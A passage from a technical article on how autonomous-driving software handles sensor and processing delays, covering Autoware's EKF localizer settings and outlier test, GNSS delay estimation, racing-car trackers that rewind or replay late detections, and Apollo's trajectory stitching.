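The filter can only use a position fix if it still has the state from the capture time. ROS Index gives the valid delays as 0 to d − 1 steps, where d is the number of stored states, so the example's five-step delay needs at least six. The table lists the main default settings of the EKF localizer.

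| Setting | Default | Meaning at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Stored states | 50 | fixes up to 0.98 s old |
| Additional delay of position fixes | 0 s | timestamps taken as correct |
| Timestamp uncertainty | 0.01 s | 0.2 m at 20 m/s |
| Smoothing steps for position fixes | 5 | correction spread over 5 steps |
| Outlier limit for position fixes | 49.5 | see below |
| Steps without a usable fix before a warning | 50 | 1 s |
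| Steps without a usable fix before an error | 100 | 2 s |

Autoware's current design document also gives the rate as 50 steps a second. The first three values in the table already appear in TIER IV's *ekf localizer*, an older version of the documentation, and the others come from a later version. These values may have changed in the latest release, and developers can set their own for each vehicle.

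A limit of 0.98 s leaves a good margin in normal operation. On He and Shi's vehicle, the slowest preprocessing and the slowest localization add up to 510 ms. But if scans queue up as in the earlier example, where a new scan arrives every 100 ms and each takes 122 ms to process, the delay of the fixes exceeds the limit in about five seconds.

The filter discards position fixes that are too old, however accurate they are. *Autoware 定位之EKF 滤波定位(四)*, a Chinese commentary on an earlier version of the source code, shows that the software issues a warning when this happens. The filter then continues with only the wheel speed and gyroscope. The missing fixes trigger an error after two seconds, by which time a car at 20 m/s has driven 40 m. Over that distance, a wheel speed that is 1% too high would put the estimate 0.4 m too far ahead, and a heading error of one degree would put it 0.7 m to the side.

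Storing more states would let the filter accept older fixes, but older fixes are less useful because each step since the capture adds uncertainty. If the delay keeps growing, fixes will eventually be too old for the larger buffer as well.

Developers can correct a constant timestamp error with the additional-delay setting, which the filter adds to the calculated age of each fix. If a lidar driver always stamps its scans 60 ms late, the right value is 0.06 s. The timestamp uncertainty setting is meant for errors that vary. It reduces the weight of a fix when its capture time is uncertain.

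Timing has to be very precise to preserve the lidar's accuracy. At 20 m/s, a timing error of 5 ms shifts a position fix by 10 cm. The stored states are 20 ms apart, so if the filter picks the nearest one, rounding can add an error of up to 10 ms, or 0.2 m at that speed. Autoware lists correct and exact timestamps as a precondition for the whole localization component, because the position can otherwise become inaccurate or unstable.

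### Spreading a correction over several steps

Fixes arrive about ten times a second, while the filter publishes a position fifty times a second. If the filter applied each correction all at once, the published position would jump at every fix, and the steering controller might react as if the car had moved. The EKF localizer therefore splits each correction into smaller ones. ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer package from autoware_core repo* still lists this smooth update, delay compensation and the outlier test among the package's features in version 1.10.0, of September 2026.

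With the default setting, the filter uses each fix in five consecutive steps and multiplies the fix's variance by five, from 0.09 to 0.45 in the example. The first gain is 0.03 / 0.48 = 0.0625, so the estimate moves forward 0.019 m instead of 0.075 m. After the fifth use, the corrections add up to 0.075 m, and the filter has taken exactly as much information from the fix as it would have in a single update.

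This works because the filter stores past states. The fix is five steps old when the filter first uses it and nine steps old the last time. Each time, the filter compares the fix with the same stored state, which moves back one place per step.

The drawback is that the full correction takes another 80 ms. A position fix near the age limit may also lose part of its effect. If it is 0.94 s old on arrival, the filter can use it only three times before it becomes too old.

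### When the outlier test rejects good fixes

Map matching sometimes produces a completely wrong position, for example in a tunnel where every stretch looks alike. Before each update, the EKF localizer therefore calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the fix is from the filter's estimate relative to their expected uncertainty. In one dimension, this is the difference divided by its standard deviation. In the example, the fix is 0.30 m from the stored state and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.03 + 0.09) = 0.35 m, so the distance is 0.87, which is not unusual.

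The default limit of 49.5 comes from a statistical table for three measured quantities. If the filter's assumptions were correct, only one good fix in ten billion would exceed it. The table applies to the square of the distance, so the limit corresponds to about seven standard deviations. Autoware's developers recommend such a loose limit because the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty is not very accurate. In TIER IV's older documentation, the default was 10,000, which effectively disabled the test.

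Delay compensation also matters for this test. Suppose a filter without it compares an exact, 100 ms old position fix with the car's present position, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.36 m. At 20 m/s the fix appears to be off by 2 m, or 5.5 standard deviations, so it passes the test and pulls the estimate backward. At 30 m/s it appears to be off by 3 m, or 8.3 standard deviations, so the filter rejects it.

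The test can also fail by rejecting correct fixes when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the car drives through a tunnel for 40 s without usable fixes, and its wheel speed sensor reads 2% too high. At 20 m/s, the estimate ends up 16 m too far ahead. If the variance grows at the same rate as in the example, the standard deviation of the expected difference is only 2.0 m at the end of the tunnel. The first good fix is 7.9 standard deviations from the estimate, so the filter rejects it.

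Waiting another 10 s makes this worse, leaving the estimate off by 20 m, or 8.8 standard deviations. The error from a wrong wheel speed grows in proportion to time, while the filter's standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of time. The filter treats the errors in each step as independent, so that they partly cancel out, but the errors from a sensor that always reads too high add up.

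The developer of FusionCore, another position filter for ROS 2, describes an example of this in the 2026 forum post *Analysis on FusionCore vs robot_localization*. The developer compared the two filters on six recordings from a robot with satellite positioning. FusionCore, which has an outlier test, was more accurate on five of them. On the sixth, satellite reception was poor for long periods. FusionCore rejected a few fixes, its estimate drifted, and the drift made it reject the next ones too. The robot_localization filter accepted every fix and recovered when reception improved.

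The developer then changed FusionCore to increase its uncertainty after a set number of consecutive rejections. This widens the limit on the accepted difference until a fix passes, and the uncertainty setting then returns to normal. On the difficult recording, the change reduced the error from 61.4 to 28.7 m, but the filter without an outlier test still did better. The result comes from the developer's own benchmark, and an error of nearly 29 m would be far too large for a car. Widening the limit also makes the filter more likely to accept a wrong fix.

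Autoware's localizer issues a warning when it rejects a position fix as an outlier, and an error after 100 steps without a usable fix. Other software or an operator can then reset the filter by sending a new starting position. The reset stops the repeated rejections only if the new position is correct.

### Estimating an unknown delay

All of this depends on knowing when the sensor took the measurement, which is often difficult with satellite receivers. *Galilean State Estimation for Inertial Navigation Systems with Unknown Time Delay* (Delama, Scheiber and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical delay of commercial receivers as 50 to 300 ms, depending on their quality and operating mode. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 1 to 6 m in that time. Random variation in the arrival time adds 20 to 30 ms.

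A filter can estimate the delay by comparing the satellite positions with the movement it calculates from the car's motion sensors. With a 100 ms delay, the satellite position lies 2 m behind the car at 20 m/s and 1 m behind at 10 m/s, so it advances 1 m more than the car does while the car slows from 20 to 10 m/s. Dividing this 1 m by the 10 m/s change in speed gives the delay, 0.1 s.

One braking manoeuvre is rarely enough to calculate the delay accurately. If each satellite position has a random error of 0.3 m, the difference between two of them has a typical error of 0.42 m, which makes the calculated delay uncertain by 42 ms. The filter therefore has to combine measurements from many changes of speed and direction.

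The method does not work when the car is stationary or driving at constant speed on a straight road. At constant speed, the satellite position stays 2 m behind the car, and the filter cannot distinguish this lag from a 2 m position error. A long motorway drive therefore provides little new information about the delay. If the receiver changed its operating mode and the delay rose by 100 ms, the sudden 2 m shift would look like a position error.

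The usual way to estimate the delay during operation is to add it to the state of an extended Kalman filter as another unknown. Delama and colleagues cite earlier research that found this biases the estimates and makes the filter understate its uncertainty, and that tuning cannot fully correct either problem. These problems arise because an error in the delay affects the position differently depending on the speed and heading, which are themselves uncertain. Delama and colleagues' own filter, an equivariant filter, accounts for these links directly by representing orientation, speed, position and time offset as one geometric object.

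They tested it on recordings from three flights of small fixed-wing aircraft, which reached 35 to 38 m/s. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) position error in metres.

| Delay | No compensation | Delay calculated after the flight | Extended Kalman filter, delay estimated in flight | Equivariant filter, delay estimated in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 ms | 2.58 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
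| 90 ms | 2.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90 ms | 2.51 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

All three compensation methods removed about three quarters of the error or more. The differences between them were small by comparison, and on the first flight the new filter had a slightly larger position error than the extended Kalman filter. The reference positions came from another onboard filter that also used satellite data, so they are not fully independent.

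The new equivariant filter outperformed the extended Kalman filter in simulations with longer delays. Delama and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each delay of 100, 200, 300 and 500 ms. The extended Kalman filter was already overconfident at 100 ms, and its errors grew with the delay until it failed completely at 500 ms. The equivariant filter found the correct delay and position in every run.

The simulated aircraft flew in circles with added waves and constantly changed orientation, which made the delay much easier to estimate than it would be in a car on a straight road. For a receiver with a constant delay, the flight results support the simpler solution of estimating the delay once, from a recorded drive with plenty of braking and turning, and entering it as the additional delay in Autoware's settings.

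## Tracking other vehicles from late detections: TUM's racing car and Autoware

Until a late position fix arrives, the software can use the ego vehicle's wheel speed and gyroscope measurements. For other vehicles, it has neither these measurements nor the drivers' pedal and steering inputs, so it has to estimate even their speed from earlier detections.

The tracker also has to match each lidar detection to one of the objects it is already following before it can correct its estimate of that object. A position fix for the ego vehicle can only belong to the ego vehicle, but a lidar detection is just a box about the size of a car. Delay makes a wrong match more likely.

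### Matching before correcting

Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, one 14 m behind the other, and the tracker knows their current positions exactly. Their detections arrive half a second late, so each detection lies 10 m behind its car's current position. The tracker accepts a match if a detection is within 5 m of a tracked car.

The front car's detection is 4 m ahead of the rear car, so the tracker matches it to the rear car and moves that car's estimated position forward. The rear car's detection has no tracked car within 5 m, so the tracker adds a third car that does not exist. The front car gets no match. If the tracker compares the detections with the cars' positions from half a second ago, both match correctly.

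In *Sensor scan timing compensation in environment models for automated road vehicles*, Rieken and Maurer describe how such mistakes arise in automated driving. Timing errors shift the predicted distances, so the tracker makes false matches, which can cause it to lose objects or recognize new ones late.

Rieken and Maurer also point out that a rotating lidar captures each object at a different time. If it turns ten times a second, it records the cars ahead and the cars behind 50 ms apart, and an object approaching at 30 m/s gets 1.5 m closer in that time. An exact correction would predict every tracked object's state at the capture time of every detection. In city traffic, their tracker had about 100 tracked objects and about 100 new detections in each cycle, so this would require about 10,000 predictions. They reduced this to one prediction per object by using the object's direction from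 the sensor to calculate when the laser would have passed over it.

### Rewinding the tracker

*Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion and Object Tracking for Autonomous Racing* (Karle, Fent and colleagues, 2023) describes a tracker built for the driverless racing car of the Technical University of Munich (TUM). When a detection arrives late, the tracker goes back to the time when the sensor captured it. The car used this tracker at speeds of up to 270 km/h.

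Each tracked car has its own extended Kalman filter, which estimates two position coordinates, the heading, the speed and the turning rate. The filter makes a prediction every 10 ms, whether or not a detection has arrived, and the tracker stores three seconds of these states, or 300 per car. When a set of detections arrives, the tracker takes these steps:

1. It reads the capture time and finds each car's stored state closest to that time.
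2. It matches the detections to these past states. An algorithm called the Hungarian method chooses the pairs with the smallest total distance, and the tracker rejects any pair that is too far apart.
3. It corrects each matched past state with the usual Kalman filter equations.
4. It carries the corrected state forward to the present with the motion model and updates the stored states along the way.

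If several sets of detections have arrived, the tracker starts with the oldest. After matching that set to the tracked vehicles, it predicts their states forward only to the capture time of the next set, then matches again.

As in Autoware's position filter, a correction to the past speed also changes the present position.

During a 2022 race in Las Vegas, the TUM car was driving at 255 km/h when it received a lidar detection of its opponent that was 211 ms old. The opponent was driving at 233 km/h and had moved 13.7 m since the capture. The closest stored state was 1.1 ms from the capture time, in which the opponent travels 7 cm. With states stored every 10 ms, this mismatch can reach 5 ms, or 0.32 m at the opponent's speed, which is about the same as the 0.3 m error that Karle and colleagues assume for the lidar.

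The 13.7 m is how far the opponent moved along the track. Because the TUM car was driving in the same direction and only 22 km/h faster, the gap between the cars changed by 1.3 m. But the tracker stores positions in fixed track coordinates, so it has to account for the full 13.7 m. The largest matching limit Karle and colleagues tested was 7 m, so comparing the late detection with the opponent's present position would have produced no match.

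The delay in the example was longer than usual. The time between the sensor's timestamp and the detections reaching the tracker averaged 151 ms for the lidar and 62 ms for the radar. It was below 191 ms for 90% of lidar detections and below 89 ms for 90% of radar detections, and the longest delays were about 325 ms. The tracker stored three seconds of states, far more than it needed for these delays.

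The lidar's average delay is 89 ms longer than the radar's, and a car at 233 km/h moves 5.8 m in that time. Without compensation, the lidar detection of an opponent would be that far behind the radar detection, and the tracker might treat the two as separate cars.

### Choosing a motion model

In the last step, the tracker uses its motion model to carry the corrected state forward to the present. Karle and colleagues compared three motion models on their race recordings. The table shows the difference between each detection and the tracker's prediction as mean ± standard deviation. Precision is the share of tracks that consistently followed a real car.

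| Motion model | Along the car (m) | Sideways (m) | Heading (degrees) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | −0.10 ± 0.72 | 0.63 ± 0.56 | 3.15 ± 2.89 | 37% |
| Constant turn rate and velocity | −0.08 ± 0.73 | 0.03 ± 0.38 | −0.11 ± 2.58 | 50% |
| Constant turn rate and acceleration | −0.06 ± 0.58 | 0.03 ± 0.38 | −0.13 ± 2.59 | 50% |

The constant-velocity model assumes that cars drive straight ahead, so on an oval track its predictions were off to one side by 0.63 m on average. Adding the turning rate almost eliminated this error.

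The effect depends strongly on the delay. If a car turns at a junction at 10 m/s on a curve with a radius of 15 m, a straight-line prediction is off to the side by 0.08 m after 0.15 s, but by 0.83 m after 0.5 s. The turning model avoids this error as long as the car keeps turning. If the driver straightens the wheel right after the capture, the turning model is off by about as much in the other direction.

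Adding acceleration to the model reduced the spread along the car from 0.73 to 0.58 m. Karle and colleagues still chose the model without it for the race because neither sensor measures acceleration directly, and the model with acceleration tended to predict cars too far ahead when they set off from a standstill.

### Indirect evidence for the compensation

Karle and colleagues had no independent record of the other cars' true positions, so they could compare the tracker only with the detections, which have errors of their own. The position differences below 0.1 m in their abstract are averages, in which positive and negative differences cancel out. The standard deviation along the car's length was 0.73 m, so an individual difference of a metre is not unusual.

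These figures also test the compensation at the wrong moment, because they compare each detection with the stored state at its capture time, before the tracker carries the state forward to the present. Karle and colleagues conclude from the small average differences that the compensation works, but they report no run with the compensation switched off. They could use the recordings for a more direct test, even without an independent record, by comparing each position that the tracker published for the present with a detection that was captured at that moment and arrived later.

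In another test, Karle and colleagues lowered the filter's rate from 100 to 10 steps a second, so the closest stored state could be up to 50 ms from the capture time. A car at 50 m/s moves 2.5 m in that time. The spread along the car roughly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.51 m, while the sideways spread hardly changed. At 50 steps a second, the spread was almost the same as at 100. The increase at the lowest rate fits a timing error, which shifts a car along its direction of travel. Karle and colleagues attribute the increase to a less accurate model of the cars' motion, and both probably contributed.

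The race was also easier than ordinary traffic. The rules required the leading car to hold a fixed speed while the other overtook it, which suits a model that assumes constant speed. The tracker discards every detection outside the track boundaries, which on a road would include a child on the pavement who is about to run into the street.

The tracker relies even more on the racetrack when it starts tracking a new car. It initially assumes that the car is driving in the direction of the track at 80% of the ego vehicle's speed, then corrects this estimate over the next few detections. On a road where the ego vehicle and an oncoming car are both driving at 20 m/s, the initial velocity estimate for the oncoming car would be wrong by 36 m/s. Using this estimate to predict the car's position 151 ms ahead would place it 5.4 m from its true position.

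Even on the racetrack, half of all tracks were either false or soon lost the real car they were following. Most of these began near the limit of the sensors' range. The tracker accepts a new car after only two matches, which lets it react early to an opponent but also creates more false tracks.

### When an older detection arrives last

A late detection is an out-of-sequence measurement if the filter has already used a newer one. This never happens with a single sensor and a constant delay, because the detections arrive in the order they were captured. It can happen often with several sensors. Suppose the lidar captures a car at time zero and the radar captures it 50 ms later. With TUM's average delays, the radar detection arrives at 112 ms and the older lidar detection arrives at 151 ms.

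The simplest solution is to ignore the older detection. MathWorks' *Introduction to Out-of-Sequence Measurement Handling*, the documentation for a commercial tracking toolbox, recommends this for most systems with a high update rate, where losing one measurement matters little. This would work poorly for the TUM car, because its slower sensor, the lidar, is also the more accurate one. The lidar alone gave a spread of 0.61 m along the car, compared with 1.18 m for the radar alone.

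A tracker can also hold back new measurements until all older ones have arrived. This buffering keeps the measurements in order, but it delays every sensor's data as much as the slowest sensor's. With TUM's average delays, a radar detection would wait about another 90 ms. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the car gets 1.3 m closer to an obstacle in that time.

Retrodiction avoids the wait by projecting the present estimate back to the capture time, comparing it with the late measurement there, and then correcting the present estimate. The uncertainty is difficult to calculate because the object's random movements since the capture time have already affected the present estimate, whereas a forward prediction can treat future random movements as independent of it. Earlier methods accounted for this only partly. *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking* (Bar-Shalom, 2000) derived an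 exact solution, and *One-step solution for the multistep out-of-sequence-measurement problem in tracking* (Bar-Shalom, Chen and Mallick, 2004) showed how to use a single calculation for a measurement that is several filter steps late. Autoware's position filter handles late measurements by keeping past states in its state vector.

A tracker that follows many objects also has to match each late detection to a track during retrodiction. The MathWorks tracker carries all its tracks back to the capture time and tries to match the detection to one of them. If none fits, it starts a new track at the capture time and predicts it forward to the present. It ignores detections older than its stored history.

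### Replaying the detections

*Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (Cellina, Corno and Savaresi, 2025) describes a more thorough form of rewinding, used for PoliMOVE, the racing team of the Politecnico di Milano. The tracker stores detections as well as past states. It runs 33 times a second, and each time it takes the detections that have arrived since the last run and sorts them by capture time. For each detection, it predicts the states of the tracked cars at the capture time, finds the car that matches and corrects that car's state.

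If a detection is older than the filter's current state, the tracker returns to the last stored state from before that detection's capture time. It puts all the newer detections back in the queue, then processes them and the late one in order of capture, repeating the matching of detections to cars. The late detection can therefore change which car a newer detection is matched to.

The TUM tracker may lose information when a detection arrives after a newer one has been processed. Karle and colleagues describe the forward step as repeated use of the motion model, and they mention stored states but no stored detections. Suppose the radar has just shown that the car ahead is 3 m/s slower than the tracker had estimated, and then a lidar detection from before the radar measurement arrives. The tracker returns to the older state, with its higher speed, and carries it forward. Unless it applies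 the radar correction again, it keeps the higher speed until the next radar detection, which places the car 0.45 m too far ahead after 0.15 s.

Replaying the detections avoids this but takes more computing time, because the tracker repeats the matching for every detection in the replayed period. The extra time is manageable with one or two opponents on a racetrack, but it would be much longer with the 100 objects that Rieken and Maurer found in city traffic.

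When the queue is empty, the PoliMOVE tracker predicts the state of every car forward to the present and publishes the result, but it does not save this prediction in the filter. The next detection therefore corrects the state from the last capture time. The method requires knowing each sensor's delay. If a sensor does not report its delay, Cellina and colleagues recommend measuring the average delay in advance and using it as a constant.

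The two racing trackers also match detections to cars differently. The TUM tracker uses a fixed distance limit, while PoliMOVE uses the Mahalanobis distance, as Autoware's position filter does in its outlier test. PoliMOVE's search area therefore grows when a car has had no detections for a while. This makes it easier to find the car again, but in dense traffic the larger area could contain the wrong car.

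PoliMOVE calculates a car's turning rate by multiplying its speed by the curvature of the track at that point, rather than estimating the rate from detections. At 60 m/s on a curve with a radius of 300 m, this gives 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. The method works as long as cars follow the track, which Cellina and colleagues consider a safe assumption near the limits of grip. At a road junction, the shape of the road does not show whether a car will turn off or go straight on.

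The evidence for the PoliMOVE tracker is more direct, because both cars carried precise satellite receivers. Cellina and colleagues compared positions from the tracker with those from the receivers during 15 overtaking manoeuvres at 160 to 275 km/h. The tracker's errors were smaller than those of the raw detections, but a constant error along the direction of travel remained, which they attribute to poor sensor calibration.

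Speeds on the oval track were almost constant here too, so they also simulated a chase on the Monza circuit, based on a recorded lap with heavy braking and acceleration. The tracker still followed the leading car consistently, though the sensor noise was artificial. They too report no comparison with the compensation switched off, so the tests support the tracker as a whole but don't show how much of its accuracy comes from replaying late detections.

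### Earlier trackers for late detections

Karle and colleagues call their delay compensation novel and write that none of the methods they reviewed explicitly compensates for perception delay. They also say their tracker is the first to be proven in real high-speed races. Older research on driver assistance contradicts the claim that the delay compensation is novel, but not the claim about racing.

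In the 2007 conference paper *Analysis of Sensor and Fusion Schedules of a Time-Triggered Sensor Fusion System*, Mauthner, Elmenreich and colleagues from Volkswagen, Audi and the Vienna University of Technology present a tracker that performs both main steps of delay compensation. It combines out-of-sequence measurements from two sensors, then predicts the tracked objects' states from the time of the newest measurement to the present. They also point out that measurements can arrive out of order even if the network delivers every message on schedule, because one sensor takes longer to process its data.

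They calculated the accuracy of buffering and of direct updates for two sensors, with cycles of 130 ms and 40 ms. The two methods were almost equally accurate at the time of the newest measurement used. The length of the prediction from that time to the present had a much larger effect. The main benefit of direct updates is therefore that the tracker can use the faster sensor's data immediately, which shortens the prediction. These results come from a simple model that includes only position and speed along one line.

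Road safety researchers later tested such methods in vehicles. *Out-of-sequence measurement processing for an automotive pre-crash application* (2009) covers a system that tightens the seat belts when a frontal crash is imminent, and concludes that buffering takes too long for this. It extends Bar-Shalom's method to a tracker that weighs several possible matches for each detection instead of choosing one. *Reliable automotive pre-crash system with out-of-sequence measurement processing* (2010) describes tests of a vehicle with several radars in real crash scenarios, using a precise laser scanner as the reference. Direct processing of late measurements significantly improved the tracking and needed less computing than earlier approaches.

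Muntzinger's doctoral thesis on the same problem, *Zustandsschätzung mit chronologisch ungeordneten Sensordaten für die Fahrzeugumfelderfassung*, also covers matching delayed detections in cluttered surroundings. An impact sensor on the test vehicle recorded when the collision happened, so the tracker's estimate of the time to collision could be checked.

The principle behind TUM's compensation was therefore at least 15 years old, and researchers had already tested closely related methods in vehicles. Karle and colleagues added a working version for races at up to 270 km/h and published the code and recordings so others can test it.

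### Autoware's tracker on the road

Autoware's tracker has to follow pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks that can move in any direction. Like the racing trackers, it matches detections to tracked objects and corrects their states with extended Kalman filters. The table lists the main timing and matching settings from the tracker's documentation, Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, and its last column shows how far a car moves in each period.

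| Setting | Default | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Delay compensation | off | – |
| Output rate with delay compensation | 10 per second | 2 m between outputs |
| Lifetime of a track | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| Warning for delay or extrapolation | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Error for delay or extrapolation | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| Largest matching distance | 1 to 5 m, depending on the classes | – |

These are the documented defaults, and developers can change them for each vehicle. None of the settings makes the tracker store past states or replay detections the way the racing trackers do.

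If developers switch on delay compensation, the tracker publishes its object list on a timer and extrapolates every object to the publishing time. The planner then receives up-to-date positions at regular intervals, even if the detector is late. But errors in the estimated speed become errors in position. If the data are 0.3 s old and the tracker wrongly estimates that a parked car is moving at 1 m/s, extrapolation shifts its reported position by 0.3 m. With the same delay, extrapolation corrects an error of 6 m for a car driving at 20 m/s.

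With the option off, the tracker skips this extrapolation, and a later module has to compensate for the delay, which it can do if the object list keeps its capture time. Only one module should make this correction. If the tracker has already extrapolated by 0.3 s and the planner adds another 0.3 s, a car at 20 m/s appears 6 m too far ahead. The default varies within Autoware. Autoware Foundation's *autoware radar object tracker*, the documentation for a separate radar-based tracker, lists delay compensation as on.

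The timer rate is a compromise too. The tracker may hold a new object for almost 100 ms before the next output, and extrapolation cannot make up for this delay because the planner has no data on the object yet. A higher rate shortens the delay but increases the computing load on the tracker and the modules after it.

Autoware uses different motion models for different kinds of road user. Autoware Foundation's *Models used in this module* describes two. One assumes a constant speed and turning rate, like TUM's model. The other represents a vehicle by its front and rear wheels. It keeps the forward speed constant but lets the sideways speed of the front wheels fade, so the predicted path of a turning vehicle gradually straightens during a long extrapolation. This limits the error if the driver has finished the turn, but it underestimates how much the vehicle turns if the driver hasn't.

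Detectors can also confuse similar classes, such as cyclists and pedestrians. Autoware therefore runs its pedestrian and bicycle models in parallel for the same object, and does the same with its models for cars and large vehicles. If the detected class changes, the tracker can switch models and keep tracking the object. This requires running two filters for each object.

The matching distance has to allow for detection errors without including neighbouring objects. In TUM's tests, the spread along the car fell to 0.32 m with a 1 m limit, but mainly because the tracker used only detections close to its prediction. Many real detections no longer matched and started new tracks, so precision fell to 13%, compared with 53% at a 7 m limit. A 7 m limit works on a racetrack with few cars, but pedestrians on a crowded pavement are often less than a metre apart. Autoware also checks the object's size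 and the Mahalanobis distance, and adapts the limits to the object's class.

The warning and error thresholds apply only to the tracker. The planner, controller and brakes add their own delays later, so the total delay can be well above 0.5 s without a warning from the tracker. The thresholds cannot be compared directly with the delays on He and Shi's vehicle, because the tracker's documentation does not define where the delay starts and ends.

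The right threshold depends on how predictable an object is. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s stops right after the sensor captures the scene, the extrapolated position is 0.75 m too far along after 0.5 s and 1.5 m after 1 s. That error can place a pedestrian who stopped on the kerb in the lane. For a parked car, even a delay of 1 s hardly matters. A lower threshold would trigger alarms earlier, but also more often during short peaks in computing load.

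The one-second lifetime is how long the tracker keeps an object that it no longer detects. Under a code change from August 2025, shown on CodeScene, every 0.5 s without a detection halves the estimated probability that the object exists, so it falls to a quarter after one second. The TUM tracker keeps a car for about 2 s without a match. When Karle and colleagues roughly halved this period, precision fell from 50% to 46%, and when they cut it to a quarter, precision fell to 38%, because the tracker dropped real cars too early.

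A longer lifetime helps the tracker keep a pedestrian when a van briefly hides them, but it also keeps false detections longer, so the car may brake for something that is not there. With a lifetime of one second, a pedestrian who disappears behind the van for 1.5 s comes back as a new object. The tracker then has to estimate the walking speed again, and without the object's history it cannot tell at first that the pedestrian is crossing the road. This failure also contributed to the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe.

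## Planning and steering for the moment a command takes effect

Even if the tracker extrapolates every object to the present, more time passes before the car acts on the result. On He and Shi's vehicle, the planning stage took 119 ms on average. *Systems and Methods for a Vehicle Controller Robust to Time Delays* (Goldberg and Butin, 2020), a patent held by Uber's self-driving subsidiary UATC, puts the further delay between a command and its execution at up to about 200 ms for steering and 300 ms for throttle and brakes. At 20 m/s, a car covers 2.4 m during planning and up to 4 m more before the wheels turn. The planner and the controller therefore both have to work from a position that the car has not reached yet.

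### Starting a new plan on the old one

Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, makes a new plan every 0.1 s. Each plan is a trajectory, a path with a time and a speed for every point. The Baidu patent *Method and System for Stitching Planning Trajectories from Consecutive Planning Cycles* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) explains that the control module discards the old trajectory as soon as a new one arrives. If the new trajectory does not continue smoothly from the old one at that moment, the control output jumps and passengers feel it.

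Apollo prevents this with trajectory stitching. The developer site CSDN has a Chinese commentary on the code, which works as follows:

1. The planner looks up where the old trajectory places the car at the current time. It also finds the point on the old trajectory that is closest to the car's actual position.
2. It calculates how far the car is from its planned position, both along the path and sideways. If either distance exceeds a limit, it gives up stitching.
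3. Otherwise, it takes the point that the car should reach 0.1 s from now and starts the new plan there.
4. It puts the last stretch of the old trajectory in front of the new plan and resets the times so that zero is the present.

The planner starts each new plan from the car's predicted position 0.1 s ahead, because computing the plan should take that long. At 20 m/s, that position is 2 m in front of the car, and the car should be just reaching it when the plan is ready.

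If planning takes 0.25 s instead, the car passes the starting point 0.15 s before the plan arrives. If the new plan brakes at 4 m/s² from its first point, the car will be going 0.6 m/s faster than planned when the controller receives it. The controller can correct this by braking a little harder. Zhang and colleagues' patent also allows a starting point more than one cycle ahead, which leaves more time for planning. But a new plan cannot change the car's motion before its starting point, so a longer lead delays the response to a new obstacle.

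In practice the car is always slightly off its trajectory, so if every plan started from the car's measured position, consecutive plans would not join smoothly and the tracking error could grow. According to CSDN, starting from the measured position would work if localization and control were perfect. Suppose the car has drifted 0.2 m to the right. A plan that starts from the car's position resets the measured error to zero, so the controller has nothing to correct at first. If the plan continues the old trajectory, the controller still measures the 0.2 m error and steers back.

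### When the car has strayed from its plan

Stitching needs a usable old trajectory. daobook's *open space trajectory provider*, a copy of an Apollo technical document, lists eight cases in which the planner starts afresh. It does so when developers have switched stitching off or a human is driving. It also does so when the old trajectory is missing, empty or incomplete, when the current time is before the trajectory's start or after its end, or when the car has strayed too far from its planned position.

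In all these cases, the planner starts from the car's measured state. If the car is almost stationary, the planner uses that state directly. Otherwise it extrapolates the state by one planning cycle with a simple motion model, so at 20 m/s the new plan starts about 2 m ahead of the measured position. The Baidu patent describes a simpler fallback that starts from the car's actual location at the end of the cycle.

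The patent's example of the limit in step 2 is 5 m, which is wider than a traffic lane, so it could only make sense along the path. Apollo's code has separate limits for deviations along the path and to the side. Within those limits, the planner starts from where the car should be rather than where it is. If the car is approaching a queue and is 2 m farther ahead than planned, the new plan includes 2 m of braking distance that the car no longer has. A tight limit avoids this but triggers more fresh starts, and therefore more jumps.

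### Putting predicted paths on the planner's clock

Apollo's prediction module gives the planner one or more possible paths for each moving object. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* explains that each path has its own probability. Each point on a path has a time, measured from a starting moment that is usually earlier than the start of the plan.

A sample message in Huawei Cloud's *自动驾驶云服务 OCTOPUS-消息topic格式示例* (2025), the documentation of a cloud service for developing self-driving cars, shows how easily a message's timestamp can be confused with an object's. The message has one timestamp for itself and another for each object, and the object's is 272 ms earlier. The sample does not state which timestamp the times on the object's predicted path count from, but the coordinates show that it is the object's. At the 4.5 s point, the object is 19.8 m from its starting position, a distance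 it would cover in 4.5 s at its predicted speed of 4.4 m/s.

To use the path, the planner has to convert each time:

time on the planner's clock = time in the path + start of the path − start of the plan

If the plan starts 0.35 s after the object's timestamp, the object's predicted point at 4.5 s falls 4.15 s after the plan starts. The planner can drop points that have a negative time after this shift, because they are in the past.

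A planner that counted from the message's timestamp would place this slow object 1.2 m behind its predicted position. For a car at 20 m/s, the error would be 5.4 m. A car ahead in the same lane would seem closer than it is, which would make the planner more careful. An oncoming car, or one approaching from behind in the lane that the ego vehicle wants to enter, would seem farther away than it is, which could be dangerous.

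At a junction, a fraction of a second can determine whether a gap is large enough. Suppose the ego vehicle will clear the crossing point 2.8 s from now, and another car is predicted to arrive there 3.0 s after the start of its predicted path. A planner that treats the path as starting now will calculate a gap of 0.2 s. But if the path started 0.3 s ago, the other car will arrive in 2.7 s, which is 0.1 s before the ego vehicle clears the point.

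The planner should also allow for the time it will take to plan. *Latency accommodation in trajectory generation* (2023), a US patent, describes a planner that uses recent delays to estimate its next one, for example 0.2 s, and predicts where objects will be after that time. Because the delay rises with the number of road users, a fixed value would be least accurate in crowded scenes.

The planner in this patent also adds a safety distance around each object, based on how hard that type of object could accelerate during the delay. For a pedestrian, this distance extends in several directions, because people can turn on the spot. For a cyclist, it extends along the direction of travel. When the delay grows, the car leaves more room as it passes. The patent reports no tests of this design.

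### Predicting the car's own position from pending commands

The plan now starts from the correct position and uses object positions for the correct time, but the steering delay remains. The software can compensate for this delay because it has a record of the commands it has already sent.

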